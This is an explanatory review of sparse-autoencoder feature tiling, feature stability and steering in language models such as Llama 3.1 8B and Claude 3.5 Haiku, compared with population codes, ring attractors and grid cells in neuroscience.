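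Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the features divide the curve into nearly separate pieces, so moving along it switches one feature off and the next one on. In dilution, several redundant features are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually. There are then many more features than dimensions, and no small group of features accounts for the curve.

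They first tested these ideas on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding points from four of the shapes. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared features, and with more, many redundant features responded to each point. In a language model, nobody knows how many such shapes contribute to an activity vector, so researchers cannot choose the best number of active features in advance.

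For Llama 3.1 8B, the group trained five types of autoencoder on activity from layer 19. The standard type penalises the sum of activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, TopK limits the number of active features per token, and BatchTopK limits the average number over a batch. Matryoshka trains nested groups of features so that the smaller groups must also produce a usable reconstruction. The group analysed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

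To test for capture, Bhalla and colleagues chose features one at a time, each time taking the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance of a curve. They then rebuilt the curve from the chosen features alone. If an autoencoder had captured the curve, the reconstruction would have stopped improving once the number of features reached the number of dimensions. On average it kept improving well beyond that point, so they place current autoencoders in the dilution regime.

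The autoencoder types also divided the same curve differently. On the circle of weekdays, TopK autoencoders separated the days by angle, while standard ones separated them with straight boundaries. Feature directions matched only weakly across autoencoders, but the features' responses to points on one particular curve matched closely. In these experiments, the shape of the curve therefore comes from the model, while the way features divide it depends heavily on the autoencoder.

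### Years with a period of ten

To study how autoencoders represent years, Bhalla and colleagues used 199 sentences that differed only in the year and plotted the ten most relevant features of each autoencoder. Many of these features had smooth, localised, overlapping tuning curves. Most autoencoders also had some features that responded to the last digit, and so peaked every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

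The regularly spaced peaks of such a feature look more like those of a grid cell on a track than the single field of a place cell, but tokenization may be a simpler explanation. Llama 3.1 splits a four-digit number into a token for the first three digits and a token for the last, and the group measured the activity at the last token. A feature that responded to the token "7" would peak at 1987, 1997 and 2007 without representing a position in time. One could test this by plotting the same features' activity for prices or page numbers that end in 7.

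Such a family can still identify a year, because a decade feature and a last-digit feature together specify it. Ten features for the last digits and twenty for the decades would distinguish 200 years. A place-like family would need either one feature per year or broader features whose relative strengths are precise enough to tell neighbouring years apart.

### Grouping features by when they are active

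Since one feature covers only part of a curve, researchers need a way to find the others. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and which Elad Schneidman and collaborators applied to populations of biological neurons in 2006. It records only whether each feature is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and gives a pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

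where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together, given the state of all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

Suppose there are only two features, each active on 2 per cent of tokens. If they were independent, they would be active together on 0.04 per cent of tokens, and the coupling J would be zero. J would be about 1.1 if they were active together on 1 per cent of tokens, and about −0.35 if they were active together on 0.01 per cent. Captured curves should give mostly positive couplings and shattered curves mostly negative ones. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings, which makes the groups harder to find.

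The group compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The measures that best separated the three families were Ising couplings and the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. The angle between feature directions did not separate them, although earlier work had used it for this purpose. In the circle example, the half-wave features at 0° and 90° are perpendicular but belong to the same circle.

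When applied to a whole dictionary, the method found families of features for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. But negative coupling alone does not identify a tiling, since features for French and German text would also exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues therefore check whether each group's activations lie in a few dimensions. They regard this kind of grouping as "a workaround, not a solution".

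### Different tuning, same geometry

A population of neurons can also keep its geometry while its tuning curves change. In an example from Kriegeskorte and Wei, the joint activity of two neurons with sinusoidal tuning curves 90° apart traces a circle as the stimulus changes. The circle is the same whether the neurons prefer 0° and 90° or 30° and 120°.

This result applies to rotations of the neurons' response patterns. The two dictionaries in the example are not related by a rotation, and they produce the same circle only after one multiplies each activation by its feature's direction. If we instead treat the activations themselves as coordinates, the distances differ:

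| Angle between two points, starting at 0° | Distance on the circle | Between half-wave activations | Between local activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.98 |

The distance between the local activations has stopped growing by a separation of 90°, because the two sets of active detectors no longer overlap. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the same saturation for narrowly tuned neurons. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shapes of the day and colour curves most accurately when they projected the activity onto the space spanned by the features' directions. Someone who studies only the activations can therefore mistake a property of the dictionary for the geometry of the model.

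### Tiling without a dictionary

In some networks, tiling is clearly a property of the model itself. The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 are individual neurons, each with its own ReLU, so their tuning curves don't depend on an autoencoder.

Each boundary head in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds most strongly at a different number of remaining characters, so the heads also tile a variable. They fit the definition of a population code better than the dictionary features do, because they are part of the model and later layers receive the sum of their outputs.

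Haiku's later layers, by contrast, read the character count from the residual stream and never receive the activations of the ten character-count features. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The curve is the simpler description, and they call the extra effort of describing it through many separate features a "complexity tax".

### Noise and redundancy

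Neurons' responses are also noisy, unlike those of dictionary features. If a neuron's spikes follow a Poisson distribution, its Fisher information is the squared slope of its tuning curve divided by its firing rate. A given slope is therefore more informative where the neuron fires less. If the noise is independent across neurons, their information adds up, so a brain can gain precision by using many neurons with similar tuning.

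Shared noise limits this gain. Suppose 100 neurons have the same tuning curve, each with a noise variance of 1. If their noise is independent, their average response has a variance of 0.01. If every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1, the variance is 0.109, and the 100 neurons are only as informative as about nine independent ones. Adding more neurons would never raise that number above ten.

Correlations can also help, depending on the tuning. Kriegeskorte and Wei measure how easily one can tell two stimuli apart by

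d² = Δfᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δf,

where Δf is the change in the average responses and Σ describes the noise and its correlations. In the earlier example with units at 40, 50 and 60, a step from 47 to 48 lowers one outer unit's response by 0.06 and raises the other's by 0.06. If the noise in these two units has a correlation of 0.5, d² is twice as large as with independent noise, because subtracting one response from the other removes much of what they share. If both responses rose by 0.06 instead, the same correlation would reduce d² by a third.

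The researcher's encoder, by contrast, computes all the dictionary features from the same activity vector, so even a million features can't contain more information about the count than the vector does. Duplicate features add no information, and although they may make the reconstruction better or worse, they do not average out errors.

If Haiku overestimates the character count on a token by 5, its activity lies 5 characters too far along the curve. All the active features then change together as they would if the line were really longer, so combining them cannot reveal the error. Noise shared across neurons in a brain can likewise mimic a change in the stimulus. More attention heads can supply the independent evidence about the count that Haiku would need to correct the error, but more dictionary features cannot.

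### Can larger dictionaries waste features on a curve?

If tiling lowers the loss, a larger dictionary might keep cutting common curves into smaller pieces instead of learning rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when this would happen. They treat training as allocating dictionary features among the quantities or concepts in the data. Suppose a curve is present on 10 per cent of tokens, and giving it one more feature would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.0001. The average loss over all tokens would then fall by 0.00001. Using the feature instead to remove a loss of 1 on one token in a million would reduce the average by a tenth as much, so training would add another piece to the curve.

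In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept falls as n^−β when n features are assigned to it. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts a dictionary covers grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller, coverage grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary 100 times larger would cover only about 25 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single common curve took up most of the dictionary, and 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

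When Michaud and colleagues trained standard autoencoders on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of features. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss had not levelled off even at 10,000 features. When the points could also vary in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, which for a circle means the four half-wave features.

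This variation causes errors when the local detectors in the example are used to rebuild a point. At a distance of 0.5 from the centre, none of the twelve detectors reaches its threshold. At a distance of 2 in a detector's preferred direction, the rebuilt vector has a length of 6.3 instead of 2. The half-wave features have no threshold and rebuild the point exactly at both distances.

Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic, but they do not settle whether real dictionaries waste features. They looked for closely packed directions in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and found few. In some of these dictionaries, 10 to 100 features had a neighbour in almost the same direction. In the one dictionary they examined further, these neighbours were never active. A dictionary for InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, which could be duplicates.

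Gurnee and colleagues argue that Haiku's count features avoid the problem, because dictionaries of different sizes produced features with similar ranges. The ten features tile the curve, since each responds over a single range of counts, unlike half-waves along fixed axes. Ten is still a small number for a curve in six dimensions, where two features per dimension would make twelve.

The agreement across sizes does not show that the tiling is part of the model, because the start of the line anchors the count curve, and similar autoencoders may find the same division even if Haiku does not use it. A circle has no such anchor. It looks the same after any rotation, so an autoencoder can place its detectors anywhere on it. A better test would be to train several types of autoencoder on Haiku's activity, as Bhalla and colleagues did for Llama, and compare the ranges of the count features.

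### Do the same features return?

Another test is to train the same autoencoder again from a different random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did this 96 times for one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each time. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share but did not eliminate it.

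The unstable features also mattered less for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because the unstable ones were active less often, and this still harmed the reconstruction much less. The individual unstable features did not reappear from run to run, but the space they spanned was similar each time. An artificial example with 100 known directions showed how this can happen. Autoencoders found the 80 unrestricted directions almost every time, but the features they learned for the other 20, which all lay in one plane, reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

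This supports the idea that autoencoders can choose different features for the same region of activity, but it does not show that the unstable features in GPT-2 are pieces of curves. Those features span roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions, compared with two for a circle and six for Haiku's count. The matching rule can also treat features as the same when two runs tile a circle differently. If a second run rotated the four half-wave features by 45°, each would still have a similarity of 0.707 with a feature from the first run and count as a match. Shifting the twelve detectors by 15° would give a similarity of 0.97, although every tuning curve would peak at a different angle.

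Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70m at each of three settings. They found that a feature was more likely to reappear across training runs if its direction was close to those of its ten nearest neighbours. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that training would have more freedom to rotate features in crowded regions. Closeness to neighbours alone ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for how often a feature was active. About 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 were allowed per token, but only 3 per cent were at 256, partly because most features at that setting were never active.

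Lim and colleagues checked whether the matches were only nearby directions by comparing when the features were active. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. In the circle example, two tilings shifted by 15° would also give a correlation of about 0.85 between matched detectors, but the second-best match would correlate at more than 0.5. Most of the features they studied therefore do not seem to belong to such densely overlapping families, though a minority could. All their runs received the data in the same order, as did those of Gerasimov and colleagues, which probably makes features easier to match.

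### Steering with one feature

Researchers often steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activity. Suppose the activity is at 0° on the circle and we want to move it to 30°. Adding the direction of the 30° detector with a strength of 1 gives a vector at only 15° and almost twice the proper length. With a strength of 3, the vector is at 23° and nearly four times the proper length. To move along the circle, we have to remove part of the old position while adding the new one, which changes the activations of four detectors. Gurnee and colleagues did the equivalent in Haiku by subtracting the average activity for one count and adding the average for another.

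Bhalla and colleagues give this as a reason steering with single features often works badly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along the curve changes behaviour smoothly, and attributes the failures of straight-line steering to treating a curved space as flat. On a circle, the straight path from 0° to 180° passes through the centre, where the activity represents no angle.

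An effect on behaviour is also weak evidence that the steered feature is a separate unit. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a feature with many close neighbours crosses a refusal threshold at a lower steering strength than an isolated one, and explains that "steering is never perfectly targeted". In the circle example, adding one detector's direction with a strength of 1 raises the input to each neighbour by 0.87. A large effect from steering with one feature might therefore come from that feature and its neighbours together.

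### Labelling one feature

The choice of dictionary also affects how well a label describes a feature. If the circle represents the time of day, a half-wave feature that peaks at noon is active from 6 am to 6 pm, and a local detector that peaks at noon is active from 9 am to 3 pm. The strongest examples of both would come from around noon, so a labeller might call both features "noon". For the half-wave feature, this label would hide that the dictionary uses it to represent every hour between 6 am and 6 pm. At 4 pm, for instance, its activation is still half its maximum.

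A label should therefore name the dictionary as well as the feature's range. Even a convincing label does not show that the feature will reappear in another run. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the automatic labels could score highly even though few features were stable. On the trained model, the labels did give some indication of stability. They mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features but only 11 per cent of stable ones, and GPT-5 could use the labels to tell the two kinds apart with 88 per cent accuracy.

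## Ring attractors and circular features in language models

The joint activity of a rodent's head-direction cells forms a ring, with one point for each direction the animal can face. When Llama 3.1 8B reads the names of the weekdays, its average activity for each day also lies on a ring, in calendar order. However, a ring attractor is a circuit defined by how its activity changes over time, so a plot of the states cannot show whether a system has one.

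### How a ring of neurons holds an angle

Theorists usually describe each neuron in such a circuit by its firing rate. If r is the list of all the rates, a standard equation is

τ dr/dt = −r + φ(Wr + b + input).

The term −r makes every rate decay towards zero over a time of about τ. Wr is the input the neurons receive from each other, b is a constant drive that all neurons share, and the last term is any signal that differs between neurons. The function φ, which is ReLU in the example below, turns the total input into a firing rate.

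Each neuron has a preferred direction, and the weight between two neurons depends only on the angle Δ between their preferred directions. With N neurons spaced evenly round the circle, the weights could be

w(Δ) = (4 cos Δ − 2) / N.

Neurons less than 60° apart then excite each other, and neurons further apart inhibit each other. If b is 2/π, or about 0.64, and there is no other input, the following pattern sustains itself:

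r(θ) = max(0, cos(θ − ψ)).

This is a bump of activity centred on the angle ψ. Its average rate over the whole circle is 1/π, so the −2 in the weights contributes −2/π, which b cancels. The cosine part of the weights contributes cos(θ − ψ). ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which leaves the original bump, so the rates stop changing.

The result is the same for every ψ, so the network has a ring of steady states. Equal firing across all neurons is also a steady state, but it is unstable, and even slight unevenness grows into a bump.

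Small errors in the height or shape of the bump decay with a time constant of at most 1.8τ, but if noise rotates the bump to a new angle, the circuit does not rotate it back. Khona and Fiete explain that large networks limit this drift because most of the noise pushes the activity off the ring, where the circuit corrects it. The variance of the remaining drift is proportional to the elapsed time divided by the number of neurons.

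The bump has to move to follow an animal's turns. Khona and Fiete describe a design with extra copies of the ring, whose weights are shifted slightly clockwise in one copy and anticlockwise in another. The two copies balance each other when the animal is still. A velocity signal makes one of them more active, which moves the bump in that copy's direction. In the example, shifting all the weights by 5° would move the bump by about 5° in each period τ, or 50° a second if τ is 0.1 seconds.

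The ring of steady states depends on an exact symmetry in the weights. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) reports that almost any change to the network's dynamics breaks the ring into separate stable points with unstable points between them. A real circuit can therefore only approximate a ring attractor. Its activity should return to the ring quickly and drift along it slowly.

### Evidence from flies and rodents

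In the fruit fly, the evidence includes the wiring of the compass neurons, which send branches into a doughnut-shaped part of the brain called the ellipsoid body. Their activity there forms a bump. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* describes how this bump follows the fly's turns, even in darkness, and stays in place when the fly stops. The bump also persists after experimenters remove a visual cue, according to *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies*.

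The bump is fairly wide. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* divides the ellipsoid body into 16 wedges and cites measured widths of 82° to 85° at half height. In the example above, the width is 120°.

*Coordination through Inhibition* divides the connections into a circuit that stabilises the bump through local excitation and global inhibition, and a circuit that shifts it clockwise or anticlockwise. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identifies a separate population of neurons that carries the angular-velocity signal and moves the bump. Khona and Fiete conclude that the fly's brain "quite literally" implements the design with shifted copies.

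Nobody has yet measured how head-direction cells connect to each other in mammals, but recordings show how their joint activity behaves. Khona and Fiete report that this activity lies on a one-dimensional ring, and that equal distances along the ring correspond to equal turns of the head. The ring is the same in REM sleep as in waking, even though the sleeping animal has no view of its surroundings to supply a direction. When the activity spontaneously left the ring, it flowed back.

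For the fly, by contrast, Khona and Fiete note that researchers have not yet characterised the full set of states. The fly's circuit may also help to integrate movement in two dimensions, in which case a ring would not fully describe it.

### Three tests

The state of a ring attractor can be summarised by two numbers, the distance ρ from the centre of the ring and the angle θ. *Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories* (2016) uses the equations

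τ_ρ dρ/dt = ρ₀ − ρ and τ_θ dθ/dt = I(t),

where ρ₀ is the radius of the ring and I the velocity input. They lead to three tests:

- **Persistence.** With I at zero, the angle stays where it is.
- **Return.** If something pushes the activity off the ring, it comes back. From a distance of 1.5 on a ring of radius 1, it reaches 1.18 after one time constant and 1.02 after three.
- **Movement.** A velocity input turns the activity along the ring, and the new angle remains when the input stops. An input of 1 that lasts for half of τ_θ turns it by half a radian, or about 29°.

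A population that merely copies an angle from its input would respond differently to experiments:

| Experiment | Ring attractor | Copy of an input angle |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the input | The angle persists | The angle is lost |
| Push the activity off the ring | It returns | It returns only while the input lasts |
| Push it to another angle on the ring | It stays there | It goes back to the input's angle |
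| Give a brief velocity signal | It turns and stays at the new angle | It does not turn |

A return to the ring is therefore weak evidence if the input is still present.

### A recurrent network trained to track heading

An artificial network can pass these tests. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output its heading. The network received the starting direction and then only its angular velocity, in steps of 25 milliseconds. Its units followed a rate equation like the one above, with added noise. The weights started random, so any ring structure had to come from training.

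Of the 88 units that were active after training, some, which the group called compass units, were tuned only to heading. Others, called shifters, were tuned to both heading and the direction of turning. Compass units with similar preferred directions excited each other, and those with opposite preferences inhibited each other. Each clockwise shifter excited compass units whose preferred directions lay slightly clockwise of its own.

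Cueva and colleagues then removed connections while the velocity input was zero. Without the connections from the compass units, the bump dissolved into diffuse activity. When they restored these connections, a bump formed again without any external input, as expected from the example if uniform activity is unstable. Without the clockwise shifters, the bump drifted anticlockwise. It held still when they removed both sets of shifters, so the compass units were enough to maintain a heading.

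In 180 runs with different starting directions, the activity started at the same point off the ring, quickly settled onto it and stayed near the correct angle despite the noise. During turns, it seemed to move through the same states. Cueva and colleagues describe this as "consistent with attractor dynamics".

The network does not fully match the fly. In the fly, each shifter connects to a single compass neuron, while in the network each connects to many. The network's shifters also inhibit compass units on the side the bump is leaving, which nobody had observed in flies at the time.

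### Circles for days and months

Language models also arrange some concepts in rings. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse-autoencoder features with similar directions and rebuilt the model's activity from one group at a time. In GPT-2, some groups produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

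The models were then asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B, which also has these circles, correctly answered 143 of 144 questions about months and 29 of 49 about weekdays. Mistral 7B got 125 of the month questions and 31 of the weekday questions right. GPT-2 got only 10 and 8 right, close to the 12 and 7 expected from guessing. A model can therefore have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

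Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use the circle by changing the activity at the token for the day or month. They moved its position on the circle to that of another day or month and set the rest of the activity to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the token's entire activity. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mostly on the angle.

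These experiments show that the model uses the position on the circle to identify the day mentioned in the question, but not that it calculates the answer by moving round the circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B, when asked for the month six months after August, instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens in layer 18, at the last token of the question. A set of 28 neurons there contributes to sums of months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. These neurons use circles too, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a year or a week.

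The main evidence comes from taking the part of the model's activity that represents the answer in one prompt and copying it into another. Copying it from the August question into an ordinary addition problem made the model write 14. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both sums correspond to March. Over 60 per cent of these interventions produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none made the model name a month. At the last token, the circle of months or weekdays became readable only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two numbers.

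This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' result, since they changed the activity at an earlier token, where the circle represents the day or month. But it rules out the most appealing comparison with a ring attractor, in which "six months" would act as a velocity signal and move the activity halfway around the circle.

### Why word statistics produce circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where the circles come from. They started with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P_i and P_j their overall frequencies. The association between them is approximately

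M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance. With enough dimensions, training finds vectors whose dot products reproduce these associations.

Suppose the association between two seasons is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. If the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) represent winter, spring, summer and autumn, their dot products equal these associations. The four vectors lie on a circle in seasonal order.

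The same reasoning works for twelve months if the association depends only on the time between them, so that January and March are as closely associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and found that it describes real text well. A table of associations with this symmetry is a sum of cosines. Apart from a constant and the fastest wave, each cosine gives a pair of coordinates that run round a circle once, twice, three times and so on. If the association falls off exponentially with time, the variance of the n-th pair is proportional to

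1 / (1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the association falls to 37 per cent. This formula is exact for a large number of evenly spaced words. With σ = 1, the slowest wave has about 3.7 times the variance of the next and 8.3 times that of the third. A plot of the two main directions therefore shows a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. For years, which do not repeat, the theory predicts an open curve. These predictions matched the vectors of word embedding models as well as activity inside large language models.

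In another experiment, the group removed all associations between pairs of months from a table of associations among 25,000 words in Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings, although the plot leaves out May because it is also a common verb. Other words preserved the order because "ski" occurs more often near December and "beach" near August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but number words were not.

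A word embedding model has no activity that changes over time, so its circle can't be an attractor. The theory also explains why GPT-2 has circles for calculations it cannot do. A larger model could still build on a circle it learned this way, so one still has to examine how the model uses the circle.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A ring attractor can hold any angle, including those between two familiar ones. Engels and colleagues saw a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activity for Monday towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

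Steering experiments seemed to support a continuous ring. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activity for each weekday. Steering along this curve moved the output probabilities through the days in order, while steering in a straight line could skip days. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with distances between the model's outputs (0.99) than straight-line distances did (0.89).

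But the fitted circle is not always the best path. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) compared such a curve, fitted using labels, with a path an algorithm found without them. Between July and September, the labelled curve bulged out to pass through the average for August. The other path was shorter and scored better at every step on a measure of how natural the outputs were. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that straight-line steering also distorts predictions where the states form an open curve, so this failure indicates curvature, not specifically a ring.

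Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, point out that the earlier steering took place at layer 28 of 32, where activity translates almost directly into output. When they instead moved the weekday activity in Llama 3.1 8B round the same kind of curve at layer 2, the output changed in steps, barely moving near each weekday and changing quickly in between. They also mapped how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each day, that extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

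They also looked for anything the model might represent between two days. Clock times shifted the activity by at most 6.3° along the ring, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the ring's plane moved the prediction by one to two hours.

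The result also held in natural text. Activity for a single weekday was widely scattered across 32,799 web page excerpts, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the typical scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, and the days formed seven separate clusters.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be an unusually discrete case, and they leave continuous quantities such as colour for later work. They also caution that researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the states a model normally uses. Part of the step pattern came from the output scores of the weekday names, but a weaker version remained without them.

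### Applying the tests to the weekday ring

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and adds its output to the residual stream:

h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l, earlier tokens).

In the rate equation, W feeds the neurons' output back to them at every moment. A transformer has no such loop within a single forward pass, because activity in a later layer cannot return to an earlier one, and attention in each layer uses activity from earlier tokens only at the same depth.

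If no layer writes to the plane of the weekday ring, an angle in that plane persists from layer to layer, but so does every other point in the plane. Activity at a radius of 1.5, for example, stays at 1.5 rather than moving toward the ring. The persistence test is therefore informative only together with the return test.

Gupta and colleagues did not design their experiments for the return test, but their results are relevant to it. Near a weekday, small pushes in any direction they tried had relatively little effect on later layers. That resembles seven separate stable states more than a ring attractor, in which pushes along the ring should last. It also resembles the broken ring in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, which has stable points with boundaries between them. But in a broken ring, the same dynamics would repeatedly pull the activity towards a stable point, while the activity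 in Llama passes through each of the 26 layers between the two measurements only once.

The distance from the centre also seems to carry information. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activity inwards along one day's spoke. When the two days were equally likely, the average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than when one was certain. A ring attractor would remove such a change by returning the activity to the ring.

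The movement test has no positive result either. Llama adds months as numbers, clock times hardly rotate the activity, and context mainly shifts the whole ring. The steering experiments move the activity along the curve, but the researchers calculate each new position themselves. In a ring attractor, a signal that gives only speed and direction has to rotate the activity from any starting angle.

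### Possible attractors across layers, text and loops

The term "ring attractor" seems to be rare in work on the features of language models. Engels and colleagues write about circular features, Karkada and colleagues about circles and loops, and Gupta and colleagues about a weekday ring. No study appears to have demonstrated a ring attractor in a language model. In the closest candidates, the time variable is something other than time within a circuit.

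In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as successive moments in time. They plotted the residual stream in two dimensions, where typical text follows a curved path through the layers. For one test sentence, they "teleported" the activity at a chosen layer by replacing it with the activity for another point in the plot, then tracked it through the next 12 half-layers. When they did this at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activity tended to move back towards its normal path. When they did it at layer 0 or 31, the activity often ended up far away.

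They describe this as "attractor-like", which is a reasonable description of the recovery in the middle layers. However, the activity returns to a path from the input to the output, not to a ring on which it could rest at any angle. If the other tokens kept their normal activity, the input was also still available, and attention could have restored the missing information, as in a population that copies its input. To exclude this, one could change all the tokens at once or block attention after the change.

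The text a model writes provides a real loop, because each new token becomes part of the next input. Suppose a model that has to report its heading after every turn writes "facing 90°", reads an instruction to turn 30° to the right, and writes "facing 120°". The heading persists in the text, and instructions change it. An experimenter could test for return by changing the last report to "facing 480°". If the model next reported 120°, it would have returned to the range of valid headings. If the experimenter wrote 125° instead, the model should continue from 125°, because that change moves the heading along the ring. Passing these tests would show that the model and its text together behave like a ring attractor, but not that any feature inside the model is one, because the heading is stored in the text.

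Looped transformers come closer to a recurrent circuit, since they apply the same block of layers several times before producing a token. The equation becomes

h_{k+1} = F(h_k, text),

with the same F at every repeat, so a state can stay fixed or attract others. *Solve the Loop* (2026) compares language models that it calls Attractor Models with ordinary transformers and with a looped model named Parcae. The largest Attractor Model, with 770 million parameters, performed about as well as an ordinary transformer with nearly twice as many parameters and twice as much training text. That is a result about performance, and it does not require a ring. If each text leads to a single stable state, the model has a point attractor for that text. The stable states for seven sentences about different weekdays could even form a circle without any of them belonging to the same attractor.

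One could test a looped model more directly by letting it process a sentence about Wednesday, then replacing the text input with a neutral one and running the loop many more times. If the model had a ring attractor, the angle for Wednesday would persist, and a push outwards from the ring would shrink with each repeat. Activity pushed to an angle between Wednesday and Thursday would stay there or drift only slowly. If it quickly settled at one of the two days, the model would have separate attractors arranged in a ring.

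## Spatial cell types in trained and untrained networks

Cueva and colleagues found units resembling head-direction cells in a network trained to track its heading, then cut connections to see what those units did. Other researchers have reported units resembling grid, place and border cells, sometimes without such a test. Two disputes bear on how much the resemblance alone can show, one about networks trained to navigate and the other about networks trained to recognise objects or not trained at all.

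### Grid cells

A grid cell fires at places that form a triangular lattice, whatever the animal's speed or direction. These cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which provides input to the hippocampus. An idealised firing map is a sum of three waves,

g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x),

where x is the position on the floor. The vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ have equal length, point 60° apart and give each wave's direction and frequency. The cell fires most where the crests of all three waves coincide. Each such point has six nearest neighbours, so neuroscientists also call the lattice hexagonal.

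A grid cell fires equally at every point of its lattice, so one cell cannot identify a place. A group of cells with the same spacing cannot either, because their combined activity repeats at that spacing. Grid cells form several groups, called modules, each with its own spacing, typically 1.2 to 1.5 times that of the next smaller one. On a straight track, the combined activity of a module that repeats every 50 cm and another that repeats every 70 cm repeats only every 350 cm.

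Many theorists explain grid cells with a two-dimensional version of the ring attractor. Its stable states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because moving one period along either of two directions returns the activity to the same pattern.

### Networks that learn to path-integrate

In 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, and separately Andrea Banino and collaborators, reported grid-like units in recurrent networks trained to path-integrate. If training on this task alone produced grid-like units, it could explain why so many species have grid cells.

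Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, supported the general idea but found problems with both results. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square rather than hexagonal. Banino's units scored no higher than smoothed random noise on the grid score, a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry. When the simulated animal left the training arena, the network's activity usually stayed at its value for the edge.

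Sorscher and colleagues trained a simpler network to take in the animal's velocity and output the activity of simulated place cells at its current position. Many hidden units developed regular hexagonal grids when they could not have negative activity and the simulated place cells had a "centre-surround" tuning curve, which is positive near the preferred place and negative in a ring around it. With a small penalty on large weights, the network also kept tracking position beyond the walls.

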